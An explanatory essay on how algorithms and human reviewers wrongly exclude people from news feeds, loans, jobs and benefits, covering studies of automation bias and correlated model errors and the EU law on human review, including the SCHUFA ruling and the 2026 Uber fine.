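Editors, curators and search engines select from far larger pools than a village, and their audiences seldom see what they pass over. In 2016 Facebook's Trending section listed popular topics beside the main feed. Software picked out topics that many users were discussing, and contractors decided which of these to list and wrote the summaries. That May, Gizmodo reported claims by former contractors that colleagues had kept out news of interest to conservatives. One of these former contractors had kept a log of the omitted topics. A US senator demanded answers, and Facebook replied that it had found no systematic bias. It said its contractors had approved conservative and liberal topics at virtually identical rates, but outsiders didn't have the records to check this.

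In August, Facebook dismissed the contractors and left the choice of topics largely to the software, with engineers overseeing it. Within days, Trending was promoting a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. Facebook closed Trending in 2018.

The episode is some evidence that the contractors had been catching false stories, but it tells us little about omissions. Everyone could see the false story, but a true story that the software passed over looked just like one that few people had discussed. The complaint about the contractors arose because an insider noticed omissions, wrote them down and talked to a reporter. When Facebook removed the contractors, it lost the people best placed to do that. Facebook could have made the software log every topic it rejected, but the log would have helped outsiders only if the company let them read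 it.

Bandy and Diakopoulos (2020), in *Auditing News Curation Systems*, spent two months comparing two sections of the Apple News app: Top Stories, chosen by human editors, and Trending Stories, chosen by an algorithm. The editors chose stories from a wider range of outlets and spread their choices more evenly among them. They also ran more stories about policy and international events, while the algorithm ran more about celebrities. But the comparison covers only the stories that each section displayed, and readers of Top Stories were no better able than readers of Trending Stories to find out which articles had been considered and dropped.

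Exclusions are hard to see in an exhibition whether a person or an algorithm selects the works. *To See or Not to See* (Srinivasan, 2024) describes The Algorithmic Pedestal, a London exhibition for which the artist Fabienne Hess and an algorithm used by Instagram each selected 20 to 30 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art's open collection. Hess chose works on the theme of loss, drawing on a collection she had built over three years. The reasons for the algorithm's choices remained largely opaque. Visitors could at least have asked Hess about her choices, although her theme explains why she included the works on display better than why she left out any one of the thousands of others.

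In a second case that Srinivasan discusses, a team at Duke University had ChatGPT select works for an exhibition from nearly 14,000 objects in the university's museum. ChatGPT called a painting a sculpture and gave another work the wrong title. These mistakes were easy to spot because the works were on display. Someone would have needed to know the rest of the collection to notice a good painting that ChatGPT had overlooked. Neither exhibition was a test of whether people or automated systems omit more.

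For web searches, Poudel, Ding and colleagues (2025) had nearly the whole collection, including what the search left out. For *Digital Gatekeepers*, they obtained nearly all the public Reddit posts for January 2023 and nearly all the Twitter posts for one day in September 2022. Reddit groups discussions into topic-based communities called subreddits, and Twitter users label posts with hashtags. The researchers searched Google for each of 1,000 words, from common to rare, limiting the results to the same sites and dates.

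Google's results contained about 35,000 of Reddit's 337,000 subreddits and about 22,000 of Twitter's 3 million hashtags. These counts don't measure suppression, because 1,000 searches would never turn up everything. It is more useful to compare how prominent each subreddit or hashtag was in Google's results with how active it was on its own site. On the researchers' scale, where a higher number means that two rankings differ more, Reddit scored 0.64 and Twitter 0.73, compared with 0.30 for random comparisons within the full data.

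Pornography and cryptocurrency were less prominent on Google than on the sites themselves, and gaming was more prominent. Much of this is probably deliberate, and many users would approve of it. It is harder to explain why Google's results underrepresented r/AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum, and a hashtag about Mahsa Amini, an Iranian woman whose death a few days earlier was major news. Poudel and colleagues can't say whether Google misapplied its own criteria, because they don't know the criteria. They suggest that moderation policies probably caused the filtering, but their data contain only the results.

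Researchers could see Google's omissions and the poor families that the Indonesian formula missed because in each case they had a fuller record that the selector had not produced.

### Is software easier to test than a person?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) argues that software can make wrongful exclusion easier to prove. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who also worked on the bail study, wrote it with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A manager who rejects a job applicant may conceal her reasons or not know them herself, and she can't judge the same application again with one detail changed and no memory of the first time. An investigator can run that test on software. The investigator can also examine what the developers chose to predict, which data they trained the model on and which facts they fed it. The argument holds only if the law makes organisations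 keep the necessary records and open them to scrutiny.

The Indonesian villages are a good test of the argument, which seems right that a formula's exclusions are easier to check than a meeting's. Suppose the formula leaves a widow off the list. An auditor who has the formula and her survey answers can recalculate her score with a thatched roof instead of a tiled one and see whether she would have received the payment. If a meeting leaves her off, nobody can run the meeting again. Someone may have mentioned a son who sends her money, and the remark, true or not, may not have been recorded.

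Rerunning software can also reveal omissions that no user would notice. Srinivasan describes MosAIc, a web app that finds similar artworks from different cultures and returns some works far more often than others. Anyone able to run enough searches could count how often each work appears and list the ones that never appear.

The widow is in a weaker position than the auditor. Sumarto and colleagues note that the formulas behind proxy means tests are complex and often secret. She could put a card in the complaint box, but she would have no score to dispute. Secrecy had put the teachers in Houston in a similar position. The researchers who studied Google could only send it searches and record the answers, and even that comparison would be hard to repeat. They collected the tweets through a free academic service and the Reddit posts through an archive they used until March 2023, and outsiders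 have since lost much of their access to such data. An organisation can test its own software at any time, but it might not publish the results.

Outsiders can test people, too. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers made-up CVs under names typical of either white or Black Americans. The CVs with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls. The researchers didn't need permission or access to anyone's reasons. But like the bail studies, the experiment could show only a pattern. For a single applicant's case, a model that an auditor can rerun would be better evidence than a manager's account of her own thinking.

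Rerunning a model also cannot reveal the effect of a fact that nobody recorded, however much access an auditor has, because it only shows how the output changes when a recorded fact changes. Alatas and colleagues give the example of a family that has become poor because one of its members is too ill to work, but still owns a large house. The formula counts the house and has no entry for the illness. An auditor could alter all 49 facts in turn and find that the formula had worked as designed. The neighbours would know about the illness, so if the auditor asked them, she could find the problem and suggest a new survey question.

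Testing the software also doesn't show who is actually poor. The Indonesian researchers counted the errors of both the formula and the meetings by visiting households and asking about their consumption. Counting errors is much harder for a bank because of the selective labels problem.

### One gatekeeper or many

Most people who look for a job or a loan try several places, so it matters whether those places make the same mistakes. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of the applicants who would repay. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three refuse the same good applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If all three use the same model and the same cut-off, the chance is 1 in 10. In both cases, the banks make 300 wrongful refusals for every 1,000 good applicants who apply to all three, but in the second case those refusals all fall on the same 100 people, who get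 no loan.

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary rule wrongs a person when many firms use it and so shut her out of a large part of the market. They don't think an arbitrary decision by a single employer or lender normally wrongs anyone, because private firms often choose on poor grounds and applicants can go elsewhere. They propose adding some randomness to the decisions so that firms don't all turn away the same people.

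In *Picking on the Same Person?*, Bommasani, Creel, Kumar and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the three-bank example, this ratio would be 10% divided by 0.1%, or 100. In their experiments, systems trained on the same data failed the same people more often than they would have by chance. Building systems on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects.

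In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning*, Toups, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in commercial products. Every available system misclassified some of the same people. When one product improved, the gains went mostly to people whom another product already classified correctly. A company that tests only its own product would see its accuracy rise but could not tell that the people every product misclassifies were no better off.

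Buying from different suppliers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Errors were also correlated when the models matched CVs to jobs, so an applicant whom one model misjudges has less reason to expect a better result from another. This problem may grow as employers move to more accurate models.

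Human gatekeepers also make related mistakes. If loan officers at all three banks distrust people from the same part of town, an applicant from there gains little by trying each bank. The CV experiment found a bias shared by many employers who had not consulted each other. Some of the variation in human decisions is also unfair. At best, having many inconsistent gatekeepers makes their mistakes less likely to affect the same person every time.

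Variation between lenders can also give an applicant evidence. If one bank refuses her but another lends to her and she repays, she can use her repayment record to show the first bank that she was a good risk. If the banks all use the same model and it rejects her, she can't build that record. Correcting the model would help her at every bank at once, but someone would first have to suspect that it was wrong, and matching refusals look like confirmation that she is a bad risk.

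## Do human reviewers notice wrongful refusals?

A bank or an employer can have someone check the software's refusals before they take effect, and many do. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review. Some laws count a reviewer's involvement as a safeguard if it is meaningful. A reviewer can stop a mistake that the applicant might never discover, but only if she notices it.

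Noticing mistakes is harder than disagreeing with the software. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom actually meet the bank's criteria. An officer who overrides 50 recommendations at random will approve two or three of those 50, along with 47 or 48 people the bank meant to refuse. A second officer overrides only 20 recommendations but is right about 18 of them. She corrects far more wrongful refusals, although she agrees with the software 98% of the time. So the rate of agreement alone doesn't prove whether reviewers are catching errors or rubber-stamping. To find out, researchers need cases in which they know the software was wrong.

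### Four ways to miss a mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a test of it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In the test, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Explanations don't necessarily help. In another experiment the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients and were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easy-to-follow explanation.

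Reviewers may also follow advice that fits their own preferences. If a loan officer distrusts people from a certain part of town, a mistaken refusal of someone who lives there won't strike her as odd. She might be willing to overrule the software in other cases, so training her to be more sceptical of it wouldn't help this applicant. It might make matters worse by encouraging her to rely on her own judgement.

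Even a careful, fair-minded reviewer can miss a mistake because she sees only what the system shows her. Aisha, the mortgage applicant whose record listed debts she no longer had, would gain nothing from an officer who read the same record. The problem is worse when software draws up a shortlist, because the reviewer doesn't see the people it wrongly left out. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports that recruiters who went through a recommended list and then searched for more candidates themselves produced results that were fairer between men and women than either people or software did alone.

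Finally, an organisation may require reviewers to give a written reason or get a supervisor's consent to override any refusal, but let them approve it with one click. Overriding is also riskier for the reviewer. If the officer lends to someone against the software's advice and he defaults, her manager will know who made the loan, but if she approves the refusal of a good customer, nobody will find out, because of the selective labels problem.

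Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to change the category. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, however, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check the debt notices, but many passed them on without proper review, partly because their targets were based on the number of notices they sent out.

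### Professionals with discriminatory software

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested in an experiment whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany completed two tasks. For the job task, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. For the loan task, they received 100 tokens, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and decided how many to pay back. The researchers also recorded each person's gender, nationality, age, education and income, and an "interview score" from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence.

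They used these records to train software to predict who would perform well. A "generic" version used all six facts about a person, and a "fair" version left out gender and nationality. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 had no software, 474 saw the fair version's grades for each applicant, and 477 saw the generic version's grades. The researchers told the last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate. To give everyone a reason to choose well, they paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

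The professionals made little use of the advice. Even when the software graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair version than the discriminatory one. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the experiment, adds that people who used the generic version rated it no less fair than the other group rated theirs, despite the warning.

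The generic, discriminatory version still changed the results. Professionals without software favoured women, but that preference disappeared with the fair version, and those who used the generic version favoured men. Professionals who worked alone also favoured Germans. The fair version didn't reduce this bias, and professionals who used the generic version also discriminated against Italians.

People can disregard most of the advice and still take on its bias, because a small influence adds up if it always pushes the same way. For example, managers working alone might pick the man in 480 of 1,000 choices between a man and a woman. If biased advice changes their minds in just 50 cases, always in the man's favour, they will pick him 530 times, even though each manager could truthfully report that she usually ignores the software.

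Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it would help, rather than automation bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab, in *Fair decision making* (2024), likewise wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Most participants would have earned more by following either version of the software every time. Judged by performance at the task, the experiment's own standard, their overrides therefore excluded better applicants more often than they reinstated them. But the software had learned from the same 528 applicants the professionals were choosing between, and the researchers did not test it on new ones. A real lender's software would probably give worse advice, because it would be assessing people it had not learned from.

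The professionals had strong preferences. Before they made any choices, only 17% of them rated an applicant's gender as irrelevant, and only 10% said the same of nationality. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants from their own country. Gaudeul and colleagues write that people overrode the fair software to suit these preferences, and followed the generic software more often when its grades matched them. However, the preferences influenced choices no more with software than without it. A manager who prefers men will often agree with software that favors men, even if she never looks at its grades. So the experiment gives good evidence that people remain biased when they use software, but weaker evidence that the software encourages their biases.

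In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants talked about how they make decisions at work. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. They wanted to know when to override software, and they complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. To do this for refusals, however, a bank would first have to collect data it doesn't normally have.

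Gaudeul and colleagues also want organisations to review overrides for signs of bias. That would catch a manager who overrules fair software to favour people like herself. But if organisations review only overrides, every manager has another reason not to overturn a wrongful refusal.

### Choosing between equally good candidates

In the Washington experiment, people followed biased advice far more closely. Wilson and colleagues asked 575 people, recruited online in the United States, to choose candidates for jobs, and analysed the 528 who provided usable data. Few of the participants were likely to be professional recruiters. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the 16 jobs ranged from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates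 were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who chose him.

Participants first made one choice without software, then three more with recommendations that the researchers had made up. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant would choose two white candidates and one non-white candidate, rather than the reverse.

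| Whom the software recommended | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
| White candidates more often | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Non-white candidates more often | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear. When the software favoured one race without excluding the other, participants favoured that race about as often as the software did. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor also followed them. Their chance of choosing mostly white candidates for a high-paid job fell by about 45 percentage points when the software recommended only non-white candidates.

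Because participants had to pick three of four equally good candidates, one race was bound to get two places. Following the software never meant rejecting a better candidate, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have approved an obviously mistaken rejection. It does show how reviewers could approve a discriminatory pattern without making any choice that looks wrong. A recruiter who checks one vacancy at a time would see two good white candidates on the list each time, and only someone who added up the results across many vacancies would see the pattern.

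This also helps explain why these participants followed the software so much more than the Joint Research Centre's professionals did. The professionals chose between applicants who differed in ways the professionals cared about, and they earned more for choosing well. The Washington participants had little to go on besides the software, and not much time. The 55% and 90% figures also measure different things, so they shouldn't be read as two estimates of how often people follow software.

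### Screeners who saw through wrong scores

Some reviewers do catch errors in real work. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, screeners have also had software that uses county records to score each case for risk. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the inputs to the scores, so screeners saw wrong scores. The researchers could later work out what the scores should have been.

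Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Besides the score, they knew what the caller had reported, which the software didn't take into account, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records. A low score for a family with a long history of serious reports would therefore have looked suspicious. A loan officer who sees only "high risk" and the data behind it has no comparable information to check the rating against.

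The study covers one tool in its early years, and the fault was an accident rather than a planned experiment. But trained staff were making real decisions, and a decision not to investigate can wrongly deny a child help. Such a decision is closer to a wrongful refusal than anything in the laboratory studies.

Judges who see risk scores don't appear to defer to them much either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They find that it has had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and they see no sign that judges rely on it too much. In the only randomised trial in real courts, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the scores followed the recommendations 70% of the time. But they didn't make significantly more or fewer mistakes about who would reoffend than judges who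 didn't see the scores. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool faded over the years.

This is reassuring about automation bias but much less so about catching mistakes. A judge who pays little attention to a score won't copy its errors, but she will still make her own. The 70% also includes an unknown number of cases where the judge would have made the same decision anyway. Most of the studies come from the United States, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search for them exhaustively. Judges are also unusually independent, and nobody can forbid them to override a score the way managers in Poland forbade their advisers.

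As in the bail study, judges who see a score may also know relevant facts that the data don't contain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges also pick up irrelevant cues, such as a defendant's manner. They describe a study of 62 judges who had information that the software lacked. Some did better than the software's recommendations, and these judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved violence or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave.

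### Software that points to the defects

A court in Los Angeles has helped to develop a tool that looks for defects in a case and shows the reviewer where they are, whereas the software discussed so far recommends a decision and leaves people to find its mistakes. The cases are default judgments, in which a court rules for the party that sued because the other side never responded. The mistake reviewers need to catch here is a judgment wrongly granted rather than a benefit wrongly refused. But the debtor is absent, so if the court's staff don't notice a defect, probably nobody will.

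*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that defendants respond to only 6% of debt-collection cases in the court it studied. The court's staff receive up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in such cases each year and spend about four minutes on each. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4%, defects such as a debt too old to sue over should have ruled out a judgment. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the company suing should have had to correct first. These groups may overlap. In a sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, but the court rejected none of the 92.

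The tool uses a language model to check each file against seven legal requirements. It marks each requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the passage or table it relied on, so the reviewer can check the result. In the experiment, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. A random half of the students had the tool.

Students without the tool judged about 88% of the requirements correctly, and students with it about 94%. Those with the tool were also 26% faster and did better on serious defects, though there were few of these. In each group, 11 reviews were of cases that the court should have thrown out. Students without the tool rejected eight, and students with it rejected nine. In the 18 reviews per group where the amount was too high, the figures were 11 and 17. Students with the tool also wrongly rejected fewer sound cases,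 so it didn't simply make them more suspicious.

Students who had the tool caught most of its mistakes, but not all. In a few cases, they accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students without the tool got right. Quoting the evidence seems to have limited automation bias but not eliminated it.

Even the students without the tool did much better than the court, rejecting eight of 11 hopeless cases when the court had rejected none of six. They had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, whereas court staff had no such checklist and averaged four minutes. Some of the court's trouble may therefore come from a lack of time rather than software. The experiment can't separate the two, because both groups of students had the same checklist and time limit.

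### Conditions for useful review

The EDPS lists 12 mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Organisations assume, for example, that software will hand unusual cases over to a person, and that this person will know what to do and have the authority to decide. They also assume that a person and a machine together must be better than either alone. The EDPS adopts Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. A reviewer needs a practical way to override the system, the information to judge its output, real authority to disagree, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting decisions to be fair. Researchers have tested some of these conditions much more than others.

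Letting reviewers override the software is not enough by itself. Participants in the Joint Research Centre and Washington experiments could choose whichever candidates they liked, but biased software still shifted their choices.

The evidence is strongest for giving reviewers information they can check the automated output against. The Allegheny screeners could compare the score with the call and the records, and the law students could compare each recommendation with the passage it came from. But the Allegheny study wasn't an experiment, and the students' experiment compared the whole tool with no tool, so it doesn't show how much the quotations contributed.

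The argument for giving reviewers real authority is based mainly on accounts of failure, such as the Polish job centres. Neither the Joint Research Centre nor the Washington researchers required anyone to justify an override, so their results can't show how much that requirement deters people. The Allegheny screeners disregarded wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval, which suggests that such a rule doesn't always stop people who have good reason to disagree.

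Some of the Washington participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that measures unconscious associations, before they saw any CVs. Some employers use this test in bias training. Participants who took it first appeared to rely about 13% less on racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues consider the result promising, though it is too weak to justify relying on such training.

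The EDPS also recommends giving reviewers enough time, training them with examples of the system's failures, and asking them to record their own judgement before they see the system's. It cites research in which such training reduced automation bias. It also suggests borrowing a practice from airport security, where software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments. This keeps screeners alert and records how many of these images they miss.

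A bank could similarly add refusals it knows are wrong to a loan officer's queue to learn how many she catches, which her rate of agreement with the software doesn't measure. But the bank could only include mistakes that an officer can detect from the file. If the file is out of date, as Aisha's was, even an officer who passes every test will approve the refusal.

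## When does the law give a right to human review?

Whether a bank must have a person review a refusal depends on where the applicant lives and how much of the decision the software made. The best-known right to human review is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. Many other countries have adopted or proposed something similar. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills and official documents on the subject. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 does. Most arguments about these laws concern the word "solely".

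### How Article 22 works

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The National Law Review lists loss of income, denial of credit or insurance and rejection of a job application as examples. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, reads the article as a ban, although the wording suggests a right that people have to claim. An organisation that makes such a decision therefore breaks the law even if nobody objects.

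The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must also contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. The organisation normally has a month to respond to a request, and can take two more months if it is complicated.

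Suppose that Aisha, the mortgage applicant whose record shows debts she has already paid, lives in the EU. If software refuses her without human involvement and no exception applies, the refusal is unlawful because a person should have made the decision. If an exception applies, the refusal is lawful, but she can demand human review and tell the reviewer about the debts. If a loan officer considers the software's recommendation and then refuses her, Article 22 doesn't apply, so it gives her no right to a review.

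That makes sense if the officer considered her case. But suppose he approved 200 refusals with a single click. If the click counts as human involvement, Aisha loses her right to have someone examine the mistake even though nobody has examined it, so she is worse off than if the bank had employed no officer.

Aisha keeps her other rights under the GDPR. Whoever made the decision, she can ask for a copy of the data the bank holds about her and have the bank correct any errors. This could help her a great deal, since her record is the problem, but correcting the record doesn't oblige the bank to reconsider the loan.

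### The case against nominal reviewers

Green argues that laws restricting "solely" automated decisions protect few people. In criminal justice, child welfare and other high-stakes areas of government, a person usually makes the final decision, so the laws don't affect many of the systems that cause public outcry. Read literally, the laws also exempt any decision with nominal human involvement, which gives organisations a reason to have someone rubber-stamp decisions. Where people have a right to human intervention, they have to request it after the decision has harmed them, and many don't know about the right or can't afford to use it.

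Another 14 of Green's documents stress that officials have discretion to disagree with the software, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term precisely. Green finds three conditions in those seven: the reviewer should have the authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and consider all the relevant information without depending on the software. He doubts these conditions would help much. Judges in several parts of the United States were free to override risk scores, and often did so to jail defendants whom the software had recommended releasing.

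Green concludes that policies of this kind legitimise flawed software and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for its mistakes to frontline staff. He bases this on the claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, which looks too strong as a general rule. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, whom Green mentions as a contrary example, disregarded many wrong scores, and more recently law students with a well-designed tool caught most of its errors. But the loophole would exist even if people were good at oversight, because a law that accepts any reviewer gives an organisation no legal reason to pay for a good one.

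He proposes that an agency should have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for a particular kind of decision, and show evidence that its planned human oversight would work. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could not use the software without approval. Before the software had refused anybody, the agency and the public would have to consider whether caseworkers catch its mistakes. The proposal wouldn't give a person whom the agency later refused a way to reopen her case, so it would work better alongside a right to review than in place of one.

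*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes a related complaint about the phrase "human in the loop", comparing its use to greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound better for the environment than they are. In robotics, sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back, and an engineer can add a person to this loop. A loan decision has no such loop, because data come in from many places and a decision goes out, usually with nothing coming back. In ordinary speech, keeping someone in the loop only means keeping them informed, so a bank could truthfully say it has a human in the loop if it only emailed an employee a list of refusals.

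*Humanwashing* recommends asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. It cites a review of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses mainly in decision tasks. So organisations can't assume that adding a person improves decisions. The finding doesn't show that the person is useless, since a pair can do worse than its better member but better than the other. *Humanwashing* also suggests that people have no protection under the GDPR once a human is involved, which overlooks rights such as Aisha's right to correct her record.

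Defenders of Article 22 reply that regulators and courts look at what the human does, whatever the organisation calls it. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection regulators, wrote in 2018 that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) likewise said that rubber-stamping a decision doesn't count as meaningful oversight. This guidance doesn't bind courts, and two sets of rulings from 2023 are better evidence of how the law works in practice.

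### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA to give her the information it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept secret how much weight it gave each fact. It also argued that Article 22 didn't apply, because it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision.

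The Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender had made a decision, the duties under Article 22 would have applied only to the lender, which did not have SCHUFA's information about the score.

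The ruling strongly supports the defenders' reply. Even if an employee at the lender signed every refusal, the score counts as the decision if the lender almost always follows it. Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to other credit checks. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

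It isn't clear how strongly a lender has to rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. The careful officer in the earlier example agreed with the software 98% of the time, and by that rate her bank draws strongly on it. Treating the software's output as the decision would give applicants more protection.

The opposite case is more worrying. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment mostly ignored the software, yet its bias still affected their choices. A court might well find that managers like these didn't draw strongly on the software. A woman who lost a job because of the software's bias would then have no rights under Article 22.

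### Symbolic review at Uber and Ola

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt more directly with people who review decisions in name only. Drivers had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software found signs of fraud. The company said a specialist team of employees had investigated the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021.

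The appeal court disagreed. It found that the employees' part in the decisions was little more than symbolic, and that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. In a parallel ruling, the court also applied Article 22 to Ola, which used software to score drivers' probability of fraud.

The Uber ruling is the better answer to Green, because Uber had people reviewing these cases. The court asked what they contributed and counted it against Uber when the company couldn't provide enough evidence. If other courts do the same, an organisation that wants to rely on human involvement will have to keep records of what its reviewers do.

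But two courts reached different conclusions about the same team, and the drivers had to sue and then appeal. Most people who lose an account won't do that. If a driver receives a message saying that a specialist has reviewed her case, she can't tell whether the specialist spent an hour on it or two seconds. She would have to go to court to find out whether she had a right to human review. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five residents didn't know that the right exists.

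In draft guidance from 2025, the same authority argued, much as the court had, that routine human sign-off isn't enough. It said human assessors must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland fined Meta in 2023 for transferring Facebook users' data to the United States.

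According to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French data protection authority, CNIL, the case began in France in 2020, when the association La Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The association added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for sending data outside the EU.

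Uber's software suspended drivers when it detected possible fraud. It might flag a driver for apparently taking an unnecessary detour to inflate the fare, or for apparently accepting a trip without intending to complete it, according to Reuters' reading of the Dutch regulator's decision in Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Low customer ratings could also lead to a suspension, and the regulator found that drivers whose ratings stayed low sometimes lost their accounts permanently.

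The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits and had not told drivers enough about them. It counted even temporary suspensions as significant, because a suspended driver can't earn anything through Uber. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, says in its notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that the conduct took place between 2018 and 2022. Some news reports give a shorter period, from 2020 to 2022.

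Uber disputes the findings and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) adds that Uber says it stopped the fraud suspensions in question in 2021 and deactivations based on ratings in 2022. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. If that report is accurate, the statement is hard to reconcile with Uber's claim that it never automated a permanent deactivation.

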